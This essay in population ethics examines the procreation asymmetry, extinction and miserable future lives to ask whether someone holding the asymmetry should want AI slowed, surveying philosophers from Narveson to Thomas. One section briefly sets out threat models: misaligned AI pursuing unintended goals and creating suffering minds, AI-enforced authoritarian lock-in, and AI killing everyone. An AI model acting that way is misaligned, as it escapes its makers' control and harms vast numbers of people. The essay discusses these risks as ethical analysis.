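# The procreation asymmetry, future miserable lives and the pace of AI development

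## The question and the ideas it needs

The procreation asymmetry is a position in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy about how many people there should be and who they should be. It holds that we are morally required not to create people with miserable lives, but not required to create people with happy ones. The example of a couple deciding whether to have a child shows the appeal of both claims. If they know that any child of theirs would live a few years in pain that no doctor could relieve, they ought not to conceive one. But they may stay childless without wronging anyone, even if they know that the child would be happy.

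The two claims have less familiar implications when the choice concerns the whole human future. Suppose that a woman who holds the asymmetry learns that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone. She objects to the killing, but she sees no further loss in the happy people who would then never exist, although a common argument for caution about AI relies heavily on that loss. She then learns that AI might instead lead to a future in which enormous numbers of people live in misery, and she objects to this very strongly. Should she want AI to arrive later?

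About 170,000 people die every day, and these deaths would continue during a delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs them against the dangers of AI and argues that people now alive would seldom gain from a long wait. The woman needs a reason to accept a delay despite these deaths. The prospect of generations of miserable people might give her one, but the loss of happy generations who would never exist cannot.

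### Miserable lives and kinds of reason

A miserable life is one so bad overall that it is worse than no life for the person who lives it. The philosophy paper *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* weighs the goods in a life against the evils and counts the life as not worth living if the evils outweigh the goods. Few ordinary hardships make a life that bad. A child in unrelieved pain does not have a life worth living, but a child with a painful illness who also has friends, games and a loving family may well have one.

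Theron Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, isolates the asymmetry with two imaginary buttons. One would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and the other would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anyone else. Pummer takes it as clear that creating Zeke is wrong, since Zeke would have a complaint, whereas nobody would exist to complain if Eve's button weren't pressed. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether that explanation works.

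His explanation is one of several person-affecting views, on which whether an act is good depends on how it affects particular people, not on how much welfare the world contains. Parents who find a better school for their daughter do something good for a particular person. If they have a second child only to add to the world's happiness, they don't save anyone from going without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Jan Narveson's slogan that we favour "making people happy" and are "neutral" about "making happy people". The slogan covers only the half of the asymmetry about happy lives, and the half about miserable lives needs the further claim that a person can have a complaint about being created at all.

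The main rival is total utilitarianism. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. Total utilitarians add that we must always bring about the best total we can. On their view, the couple's happy second child adds to the sum just as a happier first child does. Pummer objects that this could require everyone now alive to make enormous sacrifices so that the far future holds 10<sup>40</sup> happy people rather than 10<sup>20</sup>.

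The people whose welfare is at stake in a choice are necessary if they exist whichever option is chosen, and contingent if they exist under one option but not another. When the couple decide whether to have a second child, they and their daughter are necessary and the second child is contingent. In decisions about AI, the eight billion people now alive are necessary, and almost everyone who might live a few centuries from now is contingent.

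The asymmetry also concerns a particular kind of reason. A requiring reason can make it wrong not to do something, while a permitting reason can make an act permissible without making it required. Pummer illustrates the difference with a boulder that is about to crush a stranger. If you can stop it by pressing a button, the stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to press, and you must. If you can stop it only by putting your own legs in its path, you still have a requiring reason to save the stranger, but the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason not to, so either choice is permissible.

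Pummer applies this to the couple. The suffering their child would face, even in a good life, gives them a requiring reason not to conceive, while the happiness in that life gives them a permitting reason to go ahead. Without the permitting reason, a few months of suffering would make it wrong to have a child who then enjoyed sixty happy years. Other versions of the asymmetry apply to lives as wholes, so they imply no requiring reason against having a child whose life would be good overall.

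The asymmetry is harder to apply when the happiness and the misery fall to different people. Suppose the couple could conceive only twins, and knew that one would be happy and the other miserable. Theorists of the asymmetry disagree about how far, if at all, the happiness of some new people may make up for the misery of others, which is called offsetting. Although this disagreement matters little for most families, it matters a great deal for humanity, because any long future will contain some miserable lives. In *Summary*, an outline of a paper by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, Rhys Southan explains that the asymmetry then seems to imply that it would be best to have no more children. Creating the happy people would be no better than creating no one, and creating the miserable people would be worse. Mogensen resists that conclusion in his paper.

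### The two costs of extinction

Extinction would kill about eight billion people and prevent all later generations. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Teruji Thomas (2019) separates these two effects and shows how much they differ in size. There might be 10<sup>16</sup> future people, or vastly more, if things go smoothly. A one-in-a-million chance of 10<sup>16</sup> extra lives equals ten billion expected lives, more than the number of people alive today. Someone who judges outcomes by total welfare will therefore care about extinction mostly for the sake of people who do not exist yet.

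The woman who holds the asymmetry accepts neutrality about extinction. She treats the absence of future happy people as no loss but, like anyone with a person-affecting view, still counts killing the people now alive as a harm. Suppose every couple freely chose to have no children and the last generation lived out its years in comfort. She would see nothing to regret in the empty world that followed, though she would see the worst mass killing in history if a machine had killed that generation instead. Pummer likewise says he accepts that there is moral pressure to avoid extinction and denies only that the happiness of possible future people is a source of it.

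### Four outcomes on three sets of scales

The table shows what three people with different moral views would weigh in four possible outcomes. The second outcome specifies that AI leaves no sentient successors (beings that can feel), because human extinction would not necessarily end suffering. *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong, gives the example of an AI that wipes out humans and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations.

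| Outcome | Total utilitarian | Someone who counts only people now alive | Someone who holds the asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI goes well | Gains to people now alive, plus the happiness of everyone who comes later, less any misery | Gains to people now alive, such as better health and longer lives | Gains to people now alive, against any miserable lives that the future still contains |
| AI kills everyone and leaves no sentient successors | About eight billion deaths, plus the loss of all later happiness | About eight billion deaths | About eight billion deaths; the missing happy generations weigh nothing |
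| AI leads to a future with many miserable lives | The fate of people now alive, plus all later happiness less all later misery | The fate of people now alive, and nothing else | The fate of people now alive, plus the later misery, which happy lives may or may not offset |
| AI is never built | The happiness and misery of a human future without advanced AI | Ordinary lifespans, ordinary illness and the dangers of other technologies | The same as for people now alive, plus the miserable lives in a future without advanced AI |

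The last two columns differ only over lives that are worse than no life. Someone who counts only people now alive could accept an AI that gave the present generation a thousand good years and then filled the galaxy with torment, as long as the torment began late enough. The asymmetry rules that out. So if the woman has any reason to slow AI beyond those she shares with someone who counts only the living, it must come from miserable lives.

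She cannot simply borrow the total utilitarian's reasons either. For a total utilitarian, extinction is usually close to the worst thing that can happen. For her, a future full of misery may be far worse, and a policy that prevents extinction may also lead to miserable lives that would otherwise never have existed. The problem arises even in a good future. If there are 10<sup>16</sup> future people, which is Thomas's figure, and only one in ten thousand has a miserable life, there will be a trillion miserable lives, about 125 times the number of people now alive. A total utilitarian would weigh them against nearly ten thousand times as many other lives and, if those were happy, judge the future very good. If the woman held that happy lives cannot offset miserable ones at all, she would have to count the trillion miserable lives as an overwhelming objection to AI going well, and perhaps to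 human survival under any technology.

### Delay changes who is born

Slowing AI would also change which people are born in the future. A child comes from one egg and one sperm, so a couple who wait a month before conceiving will almost certainly have a different child. Large events change when people everywhere conceive, and the effects build up over generations. Derek Parfit, who made the point famous, asked how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. A ten-year delay to a technology as consequential as advanced AI would have the same effect, and after a century or two, probably nobody alive would have been born if the delay had not happened.

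This leads to the non-identity problem. In Pummer's example, a policy of cutting carbon emissions makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and gives the people living two centuries from now much better lives, but they are different people from those who would have lived under business as usual. If the people under business as usual have lives worth living, the policy would not have been better for them, because they would never have existed. A person-affecting view therefore seems to imply that rejecting the policy is not wrong, but most people think it is.

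Miserable lives do not raise the same difficulty, because a person whose life is worse than no life can object to having been created, whoever would have lived in their place. The woman who holds the asymmetry can therefore compare a world with early AI and a world with late AI, even if nobody exists in both, by how many miserable lives each contains and how bad those lives are. Thomas draws a similar practical lesson, that a great many views support efforts to reduce the number and severity of bad future lives.

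### How AI could lead to miserable lives

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. If it were powerful enough, it might create suffering minds because they were useful to it, or as a by-product of something else it was doing. Under AI-backed authoritarian rule, a government or faction uses AI to watch, police and fight, so it depends less on soldiers and officials who might refuse its orders.

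Either could be locked in. Lock-in happens when a state of the world, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes permanent or close to it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, and changes that favour new values among the past sources of instability in regimes. An AI system that enforces a dead ruler's wishes would remove at least one of these sources, because it does not age.

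An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks*, uses an earlier definition by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor: "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". A couple who knowingly conceive a child doomed to agony do something terrible, but the scale is too small for an s-risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of trillions of artificial minds doing computational work under terrible conditions.

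In these arguments, "people" has to cover any being whose life can go well or badly for it, including artificial minds. The comparison with parents is less exact for such minds. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes an imaginary company, OpenMind, that creates a mind called Emma for its own purposes and puts her through many millennia of processing to make her safe to use. The company may also have to create and destroy many failed versions of her. Unlike most parents, OpenMind does not intend to love the being it creates or to promote her happiness for her own sake, and it can foresee harms far greater than those in a typical human life. Even someone who gives parents wide freedom to take chances with a child's welfare could refuse OpenMind the same freedom.

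### What the answer depends on

Whether any of this gives the woman a reason to slow AI depends on three things. The first is how far her theory lets happy lives offset miserable ones. If no amount of happiness can offset a miserable life, almost any long future looks bad to her, with or without AI, and when AI arrives may matter less than whether the future is long. If happy lives can offset miserable ones freely, she only needs to worry about futures in which misery is widespread. Most theories that philosophers have developed fall between the two.

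She also has to judge how likely miserable futures are and how large they would be. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one who thinks it exceedingly unlikely that present methods will produce conscious AI, and who refers to the possibility of AI that can suffer as "the 0.0001% case". According to the same passage, the suffering in that case could exceed that of all factory farming ever by many orders of magnitude. A chance of 0.0001% is one in a million, so if the suffering were a million times that of all factory farming ever, the expected amount would equal the suffering from all that farming. People dispute whether a one-in-a-million guess should be multiplied out in this way. The guess also leaves out human victims of a lasting tyranny, and nobody doubts that humans can suffer.

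The remaining question is whether delay makes miserable futures less likely. Slowing AI covers any policy that delays the building or release of more capable AI, from a short pause before launch to a lasting ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is near the strict end. It proposes a globally enforced halt and argues that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to motivate it. The woman can agree, for the sake of the eight billion. But a halt that makes extinction less likely could leave the chance of a miserable future unchanged. It could lower that chance if researchers used the time to learn which artificial minds can suffer and how to keep AI under control. It could also raise it if the delay instead helped a government that meant to use AI to rule permanently.

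## Why misery counts and missing happiness does not, 1967 to 2022

The woman in the example counts miserable lives against a future but doesn't count happy lives in its favor. A critic may object that if the misery of people who do not exist yet matters, surely their happiness matters too, so she ought to regret the loss of happy generations as a total utilitarian does. To keep her position, she needs to explain why the two differ. Philosophers have offered several explanations since 1967, but some would commit her to views she may not want to hold, including that it would be better for humanity to die out.

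### From Narveson to Parfit

Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) answers a common objection, that utilitarianism gives us a duty to have children whenever they would be happy. Narveson replied that this seems to follow only if the aim is the greatest total happiness, which he said was not what the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill had in mind. He argued that any calculation of happiness presupposes the people whose happiness is in question. If a couple decide against having a child who would have been happy, nobody in the resulting population goes without happiness because of their decision. If they conceive a child who suffers, the population includes the sufferer. So a utilitarian can have a duty not to have a child, for that child's sake, but never a duty to have one. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with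 first formulating these two claims together.

Two years later Hermann Vetter (1969), in *The production of children as a problem of utilitarian ethics*, accepted a more drastic conclusion, that as far as the potential child's welfare is concerned, it is better to have no children at all. Narveson's two claims can lead to this conclusion, because the chance that a child will be miserable counts against conceiving, while the much greater chance that the child will be happy does not count in favor. Narveson did not draw this conclusion. He coined his slogan about making people happy in 1973, and later described his main point as a modest one about what utilitarians need not do.

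Johann Frick's 2014 dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the asymmetry and traces the name to a 1981 article by Jeff McMahan. Frick sets two challenges for anyone who wants to account for the asymmetry. The first is to explain why we have reasons to benefit people who exist, for instance by saving their lives, but no reason to benefit someone by giving them a good life in the first place. The second is to explain why the badness of a life is a reason against creating it, but the goodness of a life is not a reason in favour.

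Frick points out that the idea that harming people is generally worse than failing to benefit them can't fully explain the asymmetry. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem just as strong as our reasons against making an existing life miserable. Only the benefits of creation seem to lose their force, and a general difference between harms and benefits does not explain why.

Derek Parfit proposed a better explanation of the asymmetry in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), although he went on to reject it. He imagined a couple who could have a Wretched Child or a Happy Child, and suggested that it is wrong, other things being equal, to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. This principle counts against having the Wretched Child, because that would be bad for him, but not against failing to have the Happy Child, because that would be bad for nobody who ever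 lives.

Parfit's principle runs into trouble because our choices affect who ever lives. In an example of Frick's, you must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J is plainly the lesser evil. But if you create J, K never lives, so K's interests don't count under the principle. Since creating K would not have been bad for J, the principle implies that you should have created K. If you create K, it implies that you should have created J.

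Decisions about AI could have the same structure. Suppose early AI would lead to a million miserable people, and late AI to a thousand other miserable people. If AI came early, the principle would imply that we ought to have waited, and if it came late, that we ought to have gone ahead. The woman needs a theory that allows her to prefer late AI because it would lead to fewer miserable people.

### Complaints and gratitude

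Some philosophers keep Parfit's idea that a wrong needs a victim and put it in terms of complaints. On this view, an act is wrong only if someone could object to it from their own point of view. Pummer's miserable Zeke could object to being created, but if nobody creates his happy Eve, she doesn't exist to object. The J and K example causes less trouble for this view, at least in Pummer's version, which compares the complaints people would have under each option. K would have a stronger complaint than J, so you should create J.

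If someone did create Eve, she might be very grateful, which raises the question of why only complaints count. Pummer acknowledges in a footnote that his explanation relies on an asymmetry between complaints and gratitude, which looks uncomfortably like the one he is trying to explain. He replies that many people find this a compelling way to think about wrongness in general. If you leave a stranger to drown, you act wrongly because the stranger can object. If you don't do something that would have earned you thanks, and nobody has an objection, it is hard to name anyone you have wronged. Pummer does give gratitude a smaller role, as a source of permitting reasons.

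In the comments on Magnus Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* (2022), one reader could not see the appeal of ignoring people who would passionately want to exist, and who are grateful in the worlds where they do. Another replied that gratitude normally matters because the grateful person would otherwise have lacked something, but people who never exist do not lack anything. This reply will persuade someone who thinks benefits matter only as remedies for a lack, but not someone who thinks a happy life is good whether or not it remedies anything.

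A complaint theorist need not settle that dispute, because a theory of wrongness can leave open which outcomes are better. Pummer allows that beaming happy people onto a distant uninhabited planet might make the world better, but he denies that this would put us under any moral pressure to do it.

If AI killed everyone, the eight billion people alive would have the most serious kind of complaint, but the people who would have been born later would have none. If everyone freely chose a gradual end instead, there might be no complaints at all, whereas any long future will contain people who can object to being created. A theory based only on complaints therefore favours peaceful extinction over almost any future with people in it, unless something can excuse the complaints about being created.

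### Losses that count only where the person exists

In a 2011 article that Frick examines at length, Melinda Roberts proposes that a person suffers a loss whenever someone could have given them more welfare and gave them less. Unlike many philosophers, she thinks even people who never exist can suffer such losses. On her view, a loss has full moral weight if the person exists at some time in the outcome where the loss occurs, and none otherwise.

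Suppose, using invented numbers, that never existing counts as 0, Zeke's life would be worth −40 to him, and Eve's would be worth +40 to her. If we create Zeke, he loses 40, and the loss counts in full because he exists in that outcome. If we don't create Eve, she loses 40, but the loss counts for nothing because she never exists. If Eve exists at +40 but could have had +60, her loss of 20 counts. The rule therefore gives us reason to make people happier but no reason to create people because they would be happy.

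Roberts's account works only because it treats gains differently from losses. On her view, a gain matters only if it prevents a loss that matters. If gains counted wherever the person who receives them exists, Eve's 40 would count in favour of creating her and the asymmetry would fail. Frick asks what justifies the difference. Roberts answers that she wanted to find out whether a consistent principle could include both halves of the asymmetry, and that counting gains the other way would defeat that aim. She does show that the asymmetry is consistent, which is useful because critics have doubted it. But anyone puzzled by the asymmetry will be puzzled by her rule about gains for the same reason.

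In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Jacob Nebel defends the possibility that a miserable existence is worse for a person than never existing, although a happy existence is not better than never existing. He begins with a similar asymmetry about early death, explains it by arguing that some goods are conditional, and extends the explanation to coming into existence.

On Roberts's view, the losses of people whom an AI killed would count in full, because they would lose their remaining years in an outcome where they exist, but the losses of the generations who would therefore never exist would not count. Her rule does not solve the non-identity problem. If waiting ten years would replace a future of fairly happy people with one of different, much happier people, the improvement would give us no reason to wait, because nobody in the fairly happy future would suffer a loss that counts.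 Roberts accepts this kind of result. She doubts that parents do wrong if they have a happy child with an impairment when they could have had a different, happier child. Her rule does give us a reason to wait if the people replaced would be miserable, because each of them would suffer a loss that counts if we didn't wait.

### Conditional reasons

Frick begins his own explanation by criticizing how utilitarians think about welfare. They treat it as something to promote, so raising the welfare of existing people and adding new people who will have some are equally good ways to promote it. Frick argues that we think of few other values this way. We don't think, for example, that we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

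Frick's main comparison is with promises. If you promise to walk a neighbour's dog tomorrow, you have a reason to walk it. If you know you won't be able to walk it, you have a reason not to promise. But the fact that you could keep the promise is no reason to make it. Frick finds the same pattern in mountaineering. Not having an oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

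Frick thinks that our reasons to give people welfare are likewise conditional on their existence. His argument for the claim about happy lives has five steps:

1. It matters that people have welfare only because people themselves matter.
2. A person matters because of properties that give them moral status, such as the capacity to have reasons and choose ends.
3. Someone who never exists has no properties.
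4. So, if nobody creates Eve, there is nobody on whose account her missing happiness could be a matter of moral concern.
5. If her happiness alone were a reason to create her, ignoring that reason would be a matter of moral concern. Since it is not, there is no such reason.

If all reasons about a child's welfare began only when the child existed, they could not count against conceiving Zeke, whose life would be miserable. Frick avoids this problem by applying the reason to a whole conditional: I have a reason to ensure that, if I create a person, their life is at least worth living. I can comply by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living. Both options are open in Eve's case, so I may choose either. Zeke's life could not be worth living, so I have a reason not to create him.

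Frick adds that if I am going to create someone, I have a reason to create whichever possible person would have the better life, but this gives me no reason to create anyone. If there will be future people whatever we do, Frick, unlike Roberts, can count it in favour of delay that the later people would be happier, even though they would be different people.

Frick also makes the argument in a journal article, *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Aaron (2022) replies that the analogies fail, and that we can accept that we help people for their own sake without concluding that we have no reason to create happy people. *Against conditional beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick conflates two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of the world with reasons that concern the people in them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025)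 also criticize his account in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, though they find it more plausible than earlier ones.

The fourth step is open to doubt because it rests only on the outcome without Eve, where there is nobody to feel sorry for. The outcome without Zeke also has nobody to feel glad for, yet we have a reason to prefer it because of what would happen to Zeke in the other outcome. Why can't Eve's happiness, in the outcome where she exists, count in the same way? Frick has to answer that happiness gives us reasons only if the person who has it exists, and he relies on the analogy with promises to make that believable. His answer is better than Roberts's because it connects the asymmetry to something familiar. But the analogy is imperfect, because a happy life is good for the person who lives it, while making and keeping one more promise need not do anyone any good.

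Frick argues that creating a happy person doesn't make the world better, a question on which Pummer takes no position. Frick holds that if one option would make the world go better, we have some reason to choose it, and he thinks we have no reason to create a happy person for that person's sake.

If adding no one is exactly as good as adding a moderately happy person, and also exactly as good as adding a very happy person, then adding either person must be equally good. But almost everyone would rank the very happy life above the moderately happy one. Frick avoids this contradiction by arguing that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what other options are available. The woman can therefore deny that an empty future is worse than a happy one, but she can't express her neutrality about extinction by giving an empty future and every happy future the same score.

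### Caring about humanity's survival

Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone now alive infertile but so happy that they would not mind. He thought it would be wrong to take it and let humanity end, and many people agree. A total utilitarian can explain why by pointing to the happy lives that would never be lived, but the asymmetry rules out that explanation. In *On the survival of mankind*, Narveson (1983) found no basis in contractualism, libertarianism or a person-affecting form of utilitarianism for a duty to keep humanity going.

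Frick thinks the asymmetry is compatible with Glover's judgment. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake and not merely for its usefulness to anyone. He mentions its capacities for language, moral thought, art and science, and its sense of history. We normally have a reason to preserve what we value in this way. People spend money to save endangered languages, for example, without supposing that anyone would be better off speaking them. By the same reasoning, each generation has a reason to help humanity survive.

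The philosopher James Lenman had already objected to arguments of this kind. He argued that if the special qualities of white rhinos gave us a reason to want more generations of them, they would also give us a reason to want more rhinos alive at once, and it isn't clear that we have one. Frick replies that Lenman assumes the only way to respond to value is to produce as much of it as possible. We can cherish a culture and want it to last without wanting it to have as many members as possible. We also don't regret that there was no jazz in the sixteenth century, though we might be sorry if it died out now.

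The woman could accept this argument and still regret an empty world, though not for the sake of the happy people missing from it. Unlike a total utilitarian's regret, hers would not grow in proportion to the number of people the lost future would have held. Frick also allows that if conditions became so bleak that future lives were not worth living, other considerations would outweigh or silence the reason to keep humanity going. A flourishing civilisation with a trillion miserable people among many more happy ones is a harder case. The final value of humanity counts in favour of that future, but Frick's argument does not settle how much misery this value could justify.

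### Benatar's stronger asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), David Benatar goes much further than the procreation asymmetry. He argues that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. Vinding uses a similar idea against the philosopher William MacAskill, who had written that any argument against creating miserable lives would also be an argument for creating happy ones.

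Benatar uses these claims to compare existing with never existing. A person who exists has pains, which are bad, and pleasures, which are good. If that person had never existed, the absence of the pains would have been good and the absence of the pleasures would not have been bad. Never existing therefore has an advantage over existing with respect to pain and, according to Benatar, no disadvantage with respect to pleasure. It follows that coming into existence harms anyone whose life contains any pain. Even a life of pure bliss apart from one pinprick would be worse than never existing. The procreation asymmetry does not imply this, because it gives a reason only against creating lives that are bad overall.

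Critics reply that if pleasure is good and its absence is merely not bad, then existing does have an advantage, which in a happy life might easily outweigh the disadvantage of pain. Benatar answers with the example of two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly. Healthy never falls ill and could not recover quickly if he did. Quick recovery is good for Sick, but it gives him no advantage over Healthy. The example does not settle the matter, because quick recovery is useful only to people who get ill, and most of us don't think of friendship or music as mere treatments for a condition we would have been better off without.

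Benatar also argues that his claims explain why we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. This gives his claims less support if Roberts or Frick can explain the same thing without condemning the life with the pinprick. Other critics object to his conclusion about having children. Perhaps the most important objection is the autonomy objection, which Hereth describes. It holds that a strong right to decide whether to reproduce implies a general permission to have children. Even if that is correct, it shows only that parents may have children, not whether the children would have been better off never existing.

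Benatar accepts that his view implies it would be better if humanity died out, and better sooner than later. But he distinguishes extinction because people stop having children from extinction by killing, because people who already exist have an interest in going on living. Someone who agreed with him could still oppose an AI that might kill everyone. But they would also have to accept that every future with beings who feel pain would be bad for those beings, however well AI turned out. The woman can object to miserable lives without accepting any of this.

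### Do people share the intuition?

Defenders of the asymmetry often begin by noting that it seems right. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against the intuition of neutrality for almost fifteen years and still felt its pull. Philosophers may not be typical, however. In a 2019 study by the economist Dean Spears, participants read about a couple considering another child and said whether the child's future happiness or suffering was morally relevant to the decision. Nearly 75% thought both were relevant, and only 15% thought the suffering alone was.

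*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) describes that study and reports nine experiments of its own, with 5,776 participants. In one, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy, then rated how much better or worse the world would become if one extremely happy or extremely unhappy person were added. A second experiment, with 369 people, used an empty world and a world of ten billion. The table also includes a pilot study in which 101 people rated using a machine to create a happy or an unhappy person. One of the researchers described it in a comment under Vinding's critique. All ratings run from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

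| Starting point | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| A million neutral people | 5.06 (1.06 above neutral) | 3.08 (0.92 below) |
| An empty world | 5.64 (1.64 above) | 2.38 (1.62 below) |
| Ten billion neutral people | 4.74 (0.74 above) | 3.14 (0.86 below) |
| Pilot study with a machine | 4.4 (0.4 above) | 1.4 (2.6 below) |

In the first three rows, the happy and unhappy additions are almost equal and opposite, and the small differences in size were not statistically significant. These participants were not neutral about creating happy people. The answers in the pilot study come close to the asymmetry. The researcher attributed this to the wording, since a machine should make no difference to the value of a life, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from any single study.

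Other questions revealed a greater concern for suffering. In an experiment with 474 people, Caviola and colleagues asked one group what share of a population would have to be extremely happy, if the rest were extremely unhappy, for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 76%. They asked the other group what share of each person's life would have to be happy, and the average was about 75%. The participants had read torture and falling in love as examples, and may simply have thought torture more intense. So in another experiment the researchers described mild happiness and mild suffering as equally intense, and excluded the few people who rejected this. Among the remaining 278, the averages fell to about 62% for populations and 60% for individual lives, though the most common answer to both questions was 51%.

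In a further experiment, more directly relevant to a long future, 789 people compared civilisations that would last for millions of years and differ only in size. On a scale where 7 meant a strong preference for the larger civilisation, the average for happy civilisations was 5.12 for a choice between 1,000 and 10,000 people and 3.71 for a choice between one billion and ten billion. For unhappy civilisations, it fell from 3.04 to 2.32. At the largest sizes, participants wanted fewer unhappy people but did not want more happy ones. Worries about overcrowding may explain part of this, although the researchers had told participants to assume there would be none.

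Vinding argues that MacAskill, who reported the symmetrical result in *What We Owe the Future*, should have mentioned these other findings. These findings show that many people give extra weight to suffering, but not that people give no weight to the happiness of new people, as the woman does.

Participants' ability to handle the quantities involved is also doubtful. One experiment used a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the greatest bliss. On average, participants thought a world would be worth having if 82% of its people were mildly happy and 18% were at −100. If mild happiness is worth one point, adding up the points would require more than 99% to be happy. When the world's people were either extremely happy or mildly unhappy, participants required 62% to be happy, while adding up the points would require only about 1%. David Reinstein, who summarised two evaluations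 of the research for The Unjournal, which commissions reviews of published work, called it a strong start that needs further study before anyone can be reasonably confident about what people in general think.

Even a perfect survey of this kind would leave part of the question open, because the participants judged which worlds are better, and the asymmetry is a claim about what we are required to do. Someone can think a happy child makes the world better and still deny that a couple who stay childless do anything wrong. The ratings are therefore compatible with Pummer's version of the asymmetry, but they fit less well with Frick's, since he denies that a happy new life makes the world better. Spears asked about a couple's decision, which is closer to the question of what people are required to do, but a child's happiness could be relevant to that decision without requiring the couple to have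 the child.

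## Mixed and uncertain futures, 2003 to 2023

In its bare form, the procreation asymmetry covers only cases where the new people would certainly all be happy or certainly all be miserable, and no real future fits either description. The woman in the example has to judge futures in which most people are happy and some are miserable, without knowing beforehand how many of each there will be. Thomas stresses that the asymmetry is only one principle, and that hardly any theory of it is precise enough to use in, say, an economic model. He tried to supply a theory that precise, first in his 2019 talk and then in a paper of the same name, published in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* in 2023.

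### One miserable life among happy ones

Thomas begins with a case he calls Mixed Addition. Adam stands for the present generation, and Eve, Cain and Abel are people who might exist later. Each number measures how good a life is for the person who lives it, and a life below zero is miserable.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act 1 | 10 | never exists | never exists | never exists |
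| Act 2 | 10 | well off | well off | −1 |

Abel would have a complaint about Act 2, but nobody would have one about Act 1, because Adam does equally well either way and the others never exist. So if complaints are all that matter, we ought to choose Act 1, and for the same reason we ought to prefer a peaceful extinction to a long future that includes some people like Abel.

Thomas does not find this compelling, and he borrows a solution from the general theory of reasons. Joshua Gert argues in *Requiring and justifying* (2003) against the common assumption that each reason has a single strength. He thinks reasons have two strengths, requiring and justifying, which need not be equal. A permitting reason has justifying strength but no requiring strength.

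An example from Andreas Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* (2019) shows why a reason needs more than one kind of strength. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch. You may break the promise to try to save someone's life at great risk to your own. You may also stay at home and play video games instead of attempting the rescue. If each reason had only one strength, the reason to attempt the rescue would be at least as strong as the reason to keep the promise, and the reason to play video games would be at least as strong as the reason to attempt the rescue. Then you could break the promise in order to play video games, which is plainly false. Gert's distinction avoids this conclusion because the chance to save a life can justify a great deal but can't require much when the rescue is so dangerous.

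Thomas suggests that the happiness of Eve and Cain, though it can't require us to choose Act 2, might similarly justify choosing it despite Abel's complaint, in which case both acts would be permissible. Mogensen uses the same idea to resist the conclusion that humanity ought to die out. Some future children will almost certainly have terrible genetic diseases and lives full of suffering, but on his view other people's happy lives can justify letting humanity continue.

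Jeff McMahan had already found this use of happiness suspicious in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist* (2009). He pointed out that even a happy child's life contains many bad things. If these counted against having the child and the good things counted for nothing, parents could justify having a child only by the benefits to other people. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore need the good things in a life to cancel the bad ones without giving anyone a reason to create that life. Elsewhere in ethics, good things both cancel bad ones and give people reasons to bring them about. McMahan called it ad hoc to give them only the first role here, and admitted that he did not know how to justify doing so.

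Gert's distinction is a partial answer to him. The dangerous rescue also involves a reason that can justify more than it can require, though it has nothing to do with having children. But this shows only that such reasons exist. The woman still needs to explain why the happiness of new people provides them, perhaps by appealing to complaints as Pummer does. She also has to go further than McMahan, who described the cancelling only within a single life. Cancelling within a life would excuse the headaches in Eve's life but not Abel's misery. On Mogensen's version, Eve's happiness can help to justify creating Abel.

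### What the living may have to give up

In Thomas's next case, Eve, Cain and Abel would all be happy, but creating them would leave Adam with a welfare of 9 instead of 10. On a "hard" version of the asymmetry, we ought not to create them, because Adam would have a complaint and people who are never created have none. On a "soft" version, their happiness can justify Adam's loss, so either choice is permissible. Thomas remarks that if the happiness of new people can justify creating someone miserable, perhaps it can also justify a loss to someone who already exists. Mogensen's view is soft, since he thinks a couple may have a happy child even though this will burden them, their existing children and the environment.

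Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), contains a more dramatic example, in which the Earth will be vaporised next year and everyone will die painlessly. We could prevent this and secure a thousand more generations, whose lives would mostly be good, but everyone now alive would have to go through a period of suffering slightly worse for them than a painless death. Thomas writes that if we have no reason to ensure that later generations exist, we should accept annihilation. Someone with a hard view has to agree, while someone with a soft view could say that we may choose the suffering but don't have to.

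The woman's answer will affect what she thinks of people who gamble with the lives of the present generation. On a hard view, they can't defend the gamble by pointing to the happy people who may exist if it succeeds. A soft view allows that defence, but they would still have to show that the expected happiness was great enough.

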